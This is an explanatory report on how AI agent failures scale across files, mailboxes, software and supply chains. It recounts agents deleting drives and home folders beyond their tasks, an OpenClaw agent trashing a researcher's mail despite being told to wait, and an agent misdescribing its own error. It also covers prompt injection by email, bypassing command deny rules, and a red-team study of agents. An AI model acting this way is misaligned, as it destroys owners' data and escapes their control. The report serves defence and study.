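# AI agents in mailboxes, software development and supply chains: how their failures change as their reach grows

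## What AI agents do and why their reach matters

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. On its own, a language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, turns input text into output text, and a person decides what to do with the result. When the same model can run commands, send messages or change records, its output takes effect without that person. *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay from Schneier on Security, makes the same distinction between AI that generates and AI that acts, and its examples of acting include sending emails, executing financial transactions and automating supply chain processes.

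The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's Claude Cowork works on the user's desktop computer and can work with the files there. OpenClaw, which people run on a machine at home, can manage a mailbox. Software development has the most competing agents. Professional developers most often used Claude Code at work, ahead of GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*, a report on a mid-2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains. Agents can also buy things. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an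 agent that handles a company's procurement approvals and its correspondence with vendors.

### The agent loop

All of these systems run on the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as deleting a file, sending an email or placing an order. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

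Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing software tests. The model first requests a run of the tests, and the output shows three failures. It then requests the contents of the program file and the test file. Next it requests an edit and another run, and all three tests pass. Its last reply reports the fix in plain text. The model chose each step based on the previous result, so no list of actions existed for the user to see when making the request.

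The model can act on the disk or the mail server only by writing a request for ordinary software to execute. Other software can inspect that request first and refuse it. In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Developers can cap the number of cycles or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops, and Bolin notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

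Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. In an interview for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat said that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over 20 of them. If errors at each step are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That figure is too low for the testing example, where a failed test sends the agent back to repair its mistake, but it is much more accurate for tasks in which a wrong step cannot be repaired later in the loop.

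### Where the instructions sit

The model's only information about a task is the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the window holds: the conversation, file contents, command output, standing instructions, and notes from earlier sessions. In Codex, Bolin explains, each item has a label indicating how much weight the model should give it, with the system's and developer's instructions ranking above the user's. The ranking influences what the model chooses to do but doesn't block any action.

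Outside material enters the same context window, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its owner had written them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

A long session can also fill the window. The harness then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the rest fits, a step called compaction. In Claude Code the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. The model may therefore lose an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" while the owner still relies on it.

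The usual remedy is to put lasting rules in a file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code) that the harness supplies again with every request. This deals with the forgetting but doesn't make the rules binding. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer ones less reliably, and warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

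### Inherited permissions

An agent also needs access to the things it works on, and the easiest way to provide it is to let the agent run with the permissions of the person who started it. Claude Code works this way in a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If a developer's terminal is logged in to the company's cloud servers, an agent that the developer starts there to correct spelling mistakes can also access those servers.

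An agent's reach is everything its permissions and credentials allow it to read or change, whether or not the task needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that these privileges directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. They give everyday examples of excess reach, such as a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. People with few rights of their own can also exploit excess reach by getting an agent with more rights to do what they could not do directly, a pattern security engineers call the confused deputy. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. They also warn against checking those permissions only at startup.

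### Instructions and enforced limits

An owner can narrow an agent's behaviour by giving the model an instruction or by setting an enforced limit. An instruction is more text in the context window, and the model may ignore it. An enforced limit is imposed by software outside the model, so it holds even if the model ignores its instructions. A line in CLAUDE.md forbidding a command affects what the model tries to do, but a deny rule in the settings stops the harness from executing the command. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces such rules. When the harness refuses a tool call, it returns the refusal to the model as the result of that call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

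The different approach can get past a rule, because many of these rules match the wording of a command. A rule against commands beginning "git push", which upload code to a shared store, does not catch the same upload written as "git -C . push". Anthropic cautions that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A sandbox is more reliable because the operating system confines the command and everything it starts, however the model worded the command. But University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* points out that Claude Code's sandbox does not govern its built-in tool for reading files. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and tools from connected outside services must enforce their own restrictions. So when an agent reaches a mailbox or an ordering system through such a service, a sandbox around its commands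 may not protect either one.

Slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can access and when it must ask for permission. It asks through an approval prompt, where software pauses the agent until a person decides whether to allow an action. Defaults have changed quickly. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action. In newer versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in a mode where a classifier, a separate program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone.

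### One request in four settings

Suppose an owner asks an agent to "tidy this up" in a folder of documents. The agent deletes what look like duplicates and old drafts, but one of them was the only signed copy of a contract. The owner can restore it if there is a backup. Some agents provide a partial backup. Claude Code, for example, takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version. Nobody else has acted on the missing contract, but the owner may not look for it until next year.

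An agent told to tidy a mailbox may archive and delete messages, but it may also decline invitations and send the short replies that have piled up. Goldman describes an agent that arranged a dry-cleaning pickup for Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe. It settled the details with the cleaner by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection, and told him when it was done. Had the agent sent the wrong day or address, a driver would have gone on the wrong day or to the wrong place, and Greenstein could not have undone the trip from his mailbox.

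An agent asked to tidy a production system, the live software and data that customers use, might delete an old database table that looks unused because nothing has read it for three weeks. If the table feeds a monthly billing job, the job will fail for every customer at once when it next runs. Claude Code's snapshots cannot cover databases or other remote systems, so recovery depends on a backup that the agent could not also delete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario involving deliberate harm, in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, and the company loses records that an investigator would want.

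In an ordering system, the mess might be a backlog of open purchase orders. The agent finds two orders for the same part, assumes one is a duplicate and cancels it, but two factories needed the part. The supplier receives a valid cancellation, sells the stock to someone else and releases the truck. Restoring the order record takes a minute but doesn't recover the parts. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent and trust its output implicitly. An attacker exploits this trust, and because each action carries a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. An honest mistake by the purchasing agent could spread to the other agents in the same way.

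### Four properties that decide the damage

The request was the same each time, and the model could have been too. The cases differed in the agent's reach, whether the owner could undo the action, whether other people or systems acted on the result, and how soon anyone noticed.

An agent's reach limits the damage it can do, and its owner can restrict that reach before the agent starts. An action is irreversible if the owner cannot undo it, which depends more on the surroundings than on the command. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if no backup exists. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is still roughly 8,000 calls. Claude did the classifying and judged each call without seeing the rest of the session. This method could easily miss a deletion whose backup had silently failed.

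Once other people or systems act on a result, the owner can no longer correct it alone. Delay makes this worse and can also make a reversible action irreversible, as when a mail service empties its trash folder, a new backup overwrites an old one, or a supplier ships an order. The size of the harm is a poor guide to how soon anyone notices it. Customers report an outage within minutes, while a lost document or a wrong order quantity can go unnoticed for weeks.

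A typical agent mistake spreads further in mailboxes than in files, further still in software, and furthest in supply chains. In files it affects one owner, in mailboxes also the owner's correspondents, in software all the customers of a service, and in supply chains companies that have never dealt with the agent. This order is based on consequences and has little to do with when agents reached each area. Coding agents came early. Cognition's Devin, which fixed bugs and reviewed code, appeared around early 2024 (Goldman, 2026). Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and Anthropic found that their field accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on its public service. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of the code changes proposed on GitHub that September.

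The ranking holds for typical deployments but has exceptions. For example, an agent with write access to a company's shared drive can hurt far more people than one that reorders printer paper for a single office.

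## Deleted files on personal computers and shared drives

In November 2026 William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message saying it had deleted the final syllabus for his autumn 2026 course and a year's class notes from 2023 "by accident, and they are not restored", according to the text NDTV reproduces. Claude had found one wrong citation (page 485 should have been 484) but hadn't corrected it, so none of the editing he wanted was done. It then asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, or whether it should try again through a browser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

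Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. Deleting a synced file from a computer normally removes the online copy too, but Dropbox keeps earlier and deleted versions on its servers for a limited time. It also helped that the agent reported the deletion promptly. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* notes that the agent did so before Baude had noticed the loss, and dates his post about the incident to 6 November.

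The cause of the deletion is unknown. Baude said his only instruction was about page numbers and he had not asked for any tidying, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. He did not say which version of Claude he was using. The agent's apology blamed its "own carelessness" but did not identify the command that removed the files. The agent deleted a whole group of similarly named documents, which fits a single command with the wrong target better than a series of separate decisions, though this is only a guess. In other cases, owners have published the commands that went wrong on their machines.

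### How a harmless request leads to a deletion

An agent that edits documents or builds software often creates extra files, such as converted copies, test folders, and caches (stored data that a program can rebuild). Removing them afterwards is routine, though the owner may never have thought of it as part of the job. The agent usually uses a command such as "rm" on a Mac or "rmdir" on Windows. With the right options, these commands delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or sending anything to the Recycle Bin. The deletion is then safe only if the agent gives the correct path, which is the written address of the folder.

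One stray item in a delete command can erase a user's home folder. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a reposted Reddit account, describes a user who asked Claude to clean up the packages in an old software project. Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders. The last, `~/`, stands for the user's home folder, which holds the desktop, documents and saved passwords.

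The computer can also misread a path that the agent wrote correctly. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, reported such a case to the makers of Cursor, a program for writing code with agents. In July 2026 a Cursor agent converted some spreadsheets, then ran a command to delete the one temporary folder it had used. The command named the right folder, but about 40 seconds later the drive's change log had recorded some 210,000 deletions across the whole D: drive. Cursor's staff confirmed the user's diagnosis that the command's quotation marks had caused the error.

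In Seif_Maloufi's *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, the staff explained the fault in more detail. Windows' two command interpreters, PowerShell and the older cmd, treat quotation marks and backslashes differently. When an agent working in PowerShell passes a deletion to cmd, the path can be shortened to the root of the drive, the folder that contains all the others. Maloufi had asked only to clean up build caches. The staff attributed his loss to this known fault before they had seen the exact commands, so the diagnosis is less certain than in the July case.

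The July agent also did not notice the damage it had done. The command returned an error code, and a check showed that the temporary folder still existed, so the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed, although the error messages listed system folders far outside the project. A person reading those messages might have stopped the agent from going further, but the files were already gone.

### The photographer's drive

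A similar deletion had already made the news in late 2025, when a Greek photographer and graphic designer known as Tassos M lost the contents of his D: drive while using Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with agents. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes him as using the agent to sort through files. However, according to a more detailed report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, he was building a small application that would let him rate photos and then sort them into folders. The agent deleted the drive's contents while clearing that project's cache.

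The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records the command as "rmdir /s /q d:\". The "/s" option includes everything inside the folder, "/q" skips confirmation, and "d:\" is the whole drive. The agent should have named a cache folder inside the project. It later explained, in a statement quoted by Fudzilla (2025), that the "/q" option had made the deletion bypass the Recycle Bin. This is slightly wrong, because "rmdir" never uses the Recycle Bin, with or without that option. An agent's account of its own mistake can help start an investigation, but it needs checking against the logs.

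Tassos was running Antigravity in turbo mode, which lets the agent carry out tasks without asking for confirmation, according to Notebookcheck. In an interview with The Register, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said he was not a developer and knew only some HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the agent so much. But Google advertised the tool to hobbyists as well as professionals, and a hobbyist can't be expected to know what a drive root is.

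The three drive losses involved models from three companies: Gemini 3 in Tassos's case, Claude Opus 4.7 in Maloufi's and Grok 4.5 in the July case. A more capable model might write fewer bad commands, but it would do little about a command that names the right folder and still empties the drive. That fault requires a fix in the software around the model.

### Folder boundaries and careless cleanup

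Some agents delete the right kind of item, such as a folder, but in the wrong location. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a forum post by Saw_Moe, describes an agent that tried to delete one conflicting folder inside a web application but deleted the application's entire folder. Google's staff apologised and escalated the report. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user had given Codex a folder called "00_DRAFTS" to work in. By this account, the agent went up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. Nobody has independently verified either user's account, but the Codex deletions would be consistent with a command that matched the start of a name and ran one level too high.

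Folders may also not be where they appear to be. Windows lets users move personal folders such as Downloads to another drive, while programs still find them at the old address. Another user in the Codex thread had done this to save space, then asked the agent to move some source code to the same drive, and lost about 240 GB. A related feature, the junction, looks like an ordinary subfolder but leads to a different location on the disk. A program that empties a folder containing a junction may follow it and delete files the owner didn't think were in that folder. cc-safe-setup, a toolmaker's list of data losses with Claude Code, includes a report of an entire user directory lost this way.

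Cleanup can go wrong even when the safety check works. The developer Sebastien Guillemot's agents kept leaving junk in the computer's temporary folder, so he asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude then tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets. One target was Guillemot's home folder, and the script correctly identified it as dangerous. But the test's own cleanup step used the same variable, a named slot in which a program stores a value, as the test had used for its target. The cleanup deleted the home folder because the variable still held that folder's address.

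Before the test, Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and automatically switched from Claude Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch contributed to the error, because Fable generally does better on coding tasks. That makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't show that Fable would have caught the error.

### A lost television season

These owners lost their own files, but on a shared server the same mistake can delete the work of many people. This reportedly happened to The Challenge Sverige, a Swedish reality series, in October 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV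 show*, several hundred days of work were lost and several hundred people would have to help replace it. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4 disputes the agent's role, and its denial became firmer over the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. Lindqvist's wording did not rule out that an employee had used an AI tool badly, which is how Digital Trends read it, but the final statement ruled that out.

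Neither version comes with evidence an outsider could check. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 commissioned the series from the company whose server failed. Nobody has said what job the supposed agent had or which command it ran, so the case can't count as an established agent failure. The backup failure is better supported, because TV4 acknowledged it, and it would have been just as damaging if an employee had deleted the files by mistake.

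### The copies that survived

The amount of data deleted is a poor guide to how much is permanently lost. Guillemot's 700 GB home folder was far larger than Baude's folder of notes, yet he recovered most of it from session logs and from Git, a system that stores the history of a software project. He had no daily backup, so he could recover only what other systems had kept. In Sweden the edit was lost, but the season could be re-edited from the raw footage. Tassos and Maloufi had to rely on recovery software. Tassos's program did not recover his images and videos. Maloufi's recovered about 250 GB out of 300, but most of the files were corrupted.

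Recovery software works because deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. Recovery often fails on modern solid-state drives because the computer sends a command called TRIM that identifies the free blocks, and the drive clears them. Cursor's staff warned Aleksey_Nm that recovery tools would mostly return empty shells after that.

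A copy is safe only if the agent cannot reach it. A second folder on the same drive is lost when the agent empties the drive, and a local Git history is lost when the agent deletes the project folder. PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, lost its backups together with its data because the agent could delete both. Baude's version history was safe from a deletion command on his computer, but the agent had offered to try again through the browser. If that browser was logged in to Dropbox, the agent may have been able to reach the surviving copies too.

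### Protections that prevent and protections that repair

A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder can stop the error, because a command aimed at the whole drive then fails outside that folder. According to Cursor's staff, the program had a sandbox on Mac and Linux but not on Windows, where Maloufi and Aleksey_Nm lost their drives. As a workaround, one user in Maloufi's thread suggested running the program under a separate Windows account that has no administrator rights and can open only the project folder.

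Limiting an agent to one folder does not protect the files in that folder. Baude's agent needed access to the lecture notes to correct them, so such a limit would have left them exposed. Giving the agent a copy and keeping the originals out of its reach would have been safer. Users also need to know which files an agent can reach. A September 2026 report in the Codex thread describes a Mac whose Documents folder lost its contents on the day its owner first used Codex, although full access was switched off. If the report is accurate, either the limit failed or it allowed access to more than the owner realised.

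Filters on commands give weaker protection. After his loss, Aleksey_Nm installed a script that checks each deletion before it runs. It blocks any that target a drive root, start from inside the folder to be deleted, or contain the faulty quotation pattern, and it prompts him about the rest. Cursor's staff called such scripts the strongest protection available on Windows. But the script lets commands through if it crashes, and it can check only the commands passed to it. In Guillemot's case the deletion happened inside a test program, so a filter of this kind might have received only the command to run the test.

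An approval prompt might have saved Tassos's drive, if he had recognised that "d:\" meant the whole drive. It would probably not have saved Aleksey_Nm's, because the command on the screen named the correct temporary folder. Prompts also wear people down. One user in Maloufi's thread complained that Cursor's stricter setting required manual confirmation for almost everything, and asked for an automatic mode instead.

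Version history, snapshots and backups can restore deleted files, but only as they were when last copied, so an owner with a nightly backup can still lose a day's work. Snapshots on the same computer are the most convenient option but the least secure. Windows can keep earlier versions of a drive, called shadow copies, and Cursor's staff told Maloufi to look for them, but an agent running with administrator rights could delete those too. A copy on another machine or with an outside service is safer if the agent has no login for it. The owner can check that this copy works by restoring a few files from it before giving the agent access to the originals.

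## The agent that lost its owner's instruction while clearing her mailbox

Baude had given his agent no rule about deleting files because he didn't expect it to delete any, but Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail despite her instruction to wait. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she had her agent, OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she pointed it at another. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

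Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of what happened next. The agent searched the inbox, then ran a command labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", sparing only the messages on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she had "killed all the processes on the host" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

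### How much mail the agent deleted

Yue's posts, as quoted in the press, do not give the number of emails deleted. TechBriefly reported more than 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds, as did the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported that the researcher Kate Crawford said at a trade fair in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

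Crawford's version does not fit Yue's account. Yue stopped the agent partway, and even the "nuclear" command excluded recent mail and the keep list. But "attempted" seems too weak. Yue told the agent afterwards that it had been deleting her emails without her approval, so it almost certainly deleted some. The figure of 200 is plausible but unconfirmed.

Whether Yue could recover the messages matters more than how many there were. The screenshot shows Gmail commands labeled as trashing mail, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days before deleting them permanently. If the commands did what their labels described, Yue could have restored everything, though she doesn't mention in her quoted posts whether she did.

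### How compaction can remove a condition

Yue said that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. A worked example shows how this could happen. The numbers are illustrative, because Yue did not publish the size of her mailbox or of the model's context window.

Developers measure a context window in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 500, 400 emails fill it. The real limit is lower, because the window also holds the standing instructions and the agent's own tool calls, and because compaction usually starts before the window is full. In the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compaction starts by default when the window is 90% full, which in this example is 180,000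 tokens, or 360 emails. An agent reading 20 emails at a time would reach that point at the end of its 18th batch.

According to *Compaction* in OpenClaw's documentation, the harness next reminds the agent to save important notes to files, then replaces the older messages with a summary and leaves the recent ones unchanged. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. In the example, a 1,000-token summary plus the last 40 emails would use 21,000 tokens, leaving the agent plenty of room to continue.

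Yue's instruction came before all the emails the agent read in that inbox, so it would have been among the older messages. An illustrative summary might read: "The user wants old mail cleared from this inbox. 360 messages reviewed: 290 to delete, 70 to keep. Next step: continue with the older mail." The numbers are right and the task is recognisable, but the summary omits the request to wait and the word "suggest", which had limited the agent to making a list. A model that receives this summary has a list of messages to delete and a tool to delete them, but no reason to ask first.

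A summary can lose a condition even when the harness asks the model to keep it. *对话历史越来越长,OpenClaw 是怎么「压缩」掉的?*, a developer's reading of OpenClaw's source code, quotes the instructions for merging several partial summaries into one. The model must preserve active tasks, progress on batch jobs, the user's last request and any constraints, but it must also prioritise recent material over older history. Yue's condition was a constraint, but it was also among the oldest text about that inbox. In a very long session, the model would have had to keep it in both the partial summary and the merged one. OpenClaw's *Compaction* notes from January 2026 also describe a "safeguard" mode for very long histories. If summarising failed in that mode, the harness fell back on a minimal summary, which could easily omit a condition.

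The screenshot fits Yue's explanation. The agent still had a keep list and a cut-off date, so the results of its sorting had survived, but the request to wait apparently had not. Nobody has published the compaction summary, which OpenClaw would have saved in the session history on Yue's Mac mini, so Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as what Yue believes happened.

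Standing instructions to be proactive may also have pushed the agent towards acting, as another user on X suggested. Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find before the incident, but might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". The agent's apology doesn't show whether her instruction was in its context window when it deleted the mail. It admitted violating the instruction only after she had complained about deletions without her approval, and it could have written the same apology either way.

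### Why the test mailbox gave no warning

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks. If that inbox held 50 messages of the same illustrative size, they would take up 25,000 tokens, an eighth of the window, and compaction would never start. The instruction would stay in the model's context word for word, and the agent would wait for approval. Running more tests wouldn't change this if each began a new session. The tests showed that the agent followed an instruction it could read, but not what it would do once a summary replaced that instruction.

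Some commenters recommended a model with a larger context window. A 1,000,000-token window would hold 2,000 of the example's emails instead of 400, so many mailboxes would fit without compaction. But the fault would remain for larger mailboxes and longer sessions, and a small test would be even less likely to reveal it.

An owner could test whether the agent keeps an instruction by triggering compaction deliberately. OpenClaw's documentation already included a command, "/compact", that summarises older messages on request. It appears in the help text alongside *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made in the days after the incident. The owner could tell the agent to wait, let it read some unimportant mail, send "/compact", and see whether it still waits. One success would not prove much, because the model may write a different summary each time. Several runs, some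 with two or three compactions in a row, would give a much better idea of the risk.

A mailbox the owner has filled with sample messages also contains no hostile mail, which anyone could send to a real mailbox. Tom's Hardware reports readers' warnings that an email could carry a prompt injection. Researchers have run experiments with OpenClaw agents that handle other people's messages. Nothing suggests, however, that an email caused the deletions in Yue's case.

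### Why the stop messages failed

The harness can either recognise a stop message as a command and end the run itself, or treat it as conversation and pass it to the model. OpenClaw's old code ended a run only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". It ignored capitalisation, so "STOP" would have matched, but "STOP OPENCLAW" and Yue's other two orders did not.

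The harness would therefore have treated her orders as ordinary messages. In January 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed "collect" as the default for messages that arrived during a run, so the harness held them and delivered them together after the run ended. openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, still had this default in April, so Yue's version probably had it too. If she hadn't changed the setting, the model did not receive her orders while it was deleting her mail.

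If the owner's commands were still waiting in a queue, a more obedient model would have gone on deleting too. The incident would then not be evidence of disobedience, although the OECD summary describes the agent as ignoring its owner's commands.

Killing the processes worked because it shut down the harness, leaving no program to carry out the model's tool calls. This method doesn't depend on how a message is worded or whether the model follows it, but it requires access to the machine. If Yue had been at the office and the Mac mini at home, she would have needed a remote login. She could also have used a phone to revoke the agent's access in her Google account settings. That would have cut the agent off from the mailbox while it was still running, though perhaps not instantly.

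### What OpenClaw changed about stopping

OpenClaw expanded its list of stop phrases within about two days. The first version of the change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" and made the check ignore punctuation at the end of a message. One of its automated tests still required the agent to keep running after "do not do that". The release notes for the next version (OpenClaw, 2026) list that phrase as a stop command too, along with stop words in several other languages. All three of Yue's orders would now end a run. The notes don't mention her, but the choice of phrases strongly suggests a connection.

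The harness still compares the whole message with a fixed list of stop phrases. "Stop deleting my emails" is a clear order, but it isn't on the list OpenClaw published in its help pages in September 2026. Neither is "wait", which the February code accepted. A panicking owner is unlikely to remember which phrases count, so a stop button is safer. OpenClaw's browser interface has one, but Yue was sending chat messages from her phone.

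OpenClaw has also changed how it handles messages that aren't on the list. According to its *Command queue* page, the default is now "steer", which passes a new message to the model during the run. The message normally waits until the current tool call finishes and reaches the model before its next decision, according to *Steering queue*. With this setting, the model might have received "Do not do that" within seconds.

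However, a single tool call can do a lot of damage. One of the agent's commands in Yue's screenshot carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which suggests that the agent had written a loop, a command that repeats until it has nothing left to do. The harness would count the whole loop as one tool call, so a steered message could arrive after the last old email had gone. According to the documentation, asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped. To get confirmation, the owner has to use a stop command, which takes a separate path and reports whether it succeeded. Ending processes that the agent has started in the background requires another command.

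Even killing the processes may be less final than it was in February. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but an owner who has just killed a runaway agent would not want it to resume its task. That owner should withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox before restarting OpenClaw.

### Keeping the instruction in a file

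After the incident, the agent wrote the rule "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute" into its memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file effectively survives compaction, unlike an instruction given only in the chat. If Yue's account of the cause is right, putting the rule in that file beforehand might have prevented the deletions.

OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* later let owners choose which sections of AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, the harness gives the model again after compaction. The documentation's example uses sections called "Session Startup" and "Red Lines". An owner who writes "never delete mail without approval" under some other heading would have to add that heading to the setting. OpenClaw's *fix(security): remove post-compaction audit injection message* removed a different message that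 the project had been inserting after compaction, because that message gave attackers a lasting route for prompt injection. The change left the summary and the reloaded sections in place.

A reloaded rule, like the rules in CLAUDE.md, isn't binding. Either kind may also conflict with other rules, which is why Yue had searched for stray "be proactive" lines. An agent that can add a rule to its own memory file can presumably remove or reword one too.

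### Limiting what the agent can delete

Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make without permission to delete anything. Google lets owners grant a program read-only access to Gmail. With that access, the agent could not have deleted any messages, even if it had lost every instruction. After reading its suggestions, Yue would have deleted the messages herself or granted the agent wider access.

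Her setup made this harder, because the agent had legitimate archiving work in other accounts. Each command in the screenshot included an account name, so the agent seems to have used one mail program with logins for several mailboxes. Separate permissions for each login would have let it archive mail in the old accounts but only read mail in the new one. The read-only limit would also have had to cover every route to the mailbox, including any browser on the Mac mini logged in to that account.

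An approval prompt from the harness would have been closer to what Yue wanted. OpenClaw's February release notes mention a mode that prompts the owner about any command not on an approved list. But the same program searched her mail and deleted it, so if the owner approves the whole program to avoid a prompt for every search, deletions may go through too. The prompt has to distinguish reading from deleting, and for a large mailbox it should show the whole batch, since nobody will read 300 separate requests carefully.

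An agent that needs to delete mail can have permission to move messages to the trash but not to empty it. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, so an owner who slept through an overnight clear-out could still recover them, but one who first missed a message five weeks later could not.

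## Agents that act on other people's email

Limits on deletion protect the mail an owner already has, but they do not control what strangers send to the mailbox or what the agent sends from it. Neither is known to have played a part in Yue's case.

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the agent that manages it. The mailbox may hold bank details, medical letters and other people's confidences. It also receives password-reset messages for the owner's other accounts, so a stranger who gets the agent to forward one may be able to take over that account. The agent's messages go out under the owner's name, so someone who receives a wrong price or a false accusation will reasonably hold the owner responsible.

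### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe in detail how agents behaved under this kind of pressure. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server), with email and the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases, most of them failures.

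The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite the files that held their own instructions. OpenClaw's security advice is not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels, and the researchers did not follow it. The results therefore describe a loosely secured installation. But a public email address lets strangers reach an agent even if its owner has secured every chat channel.

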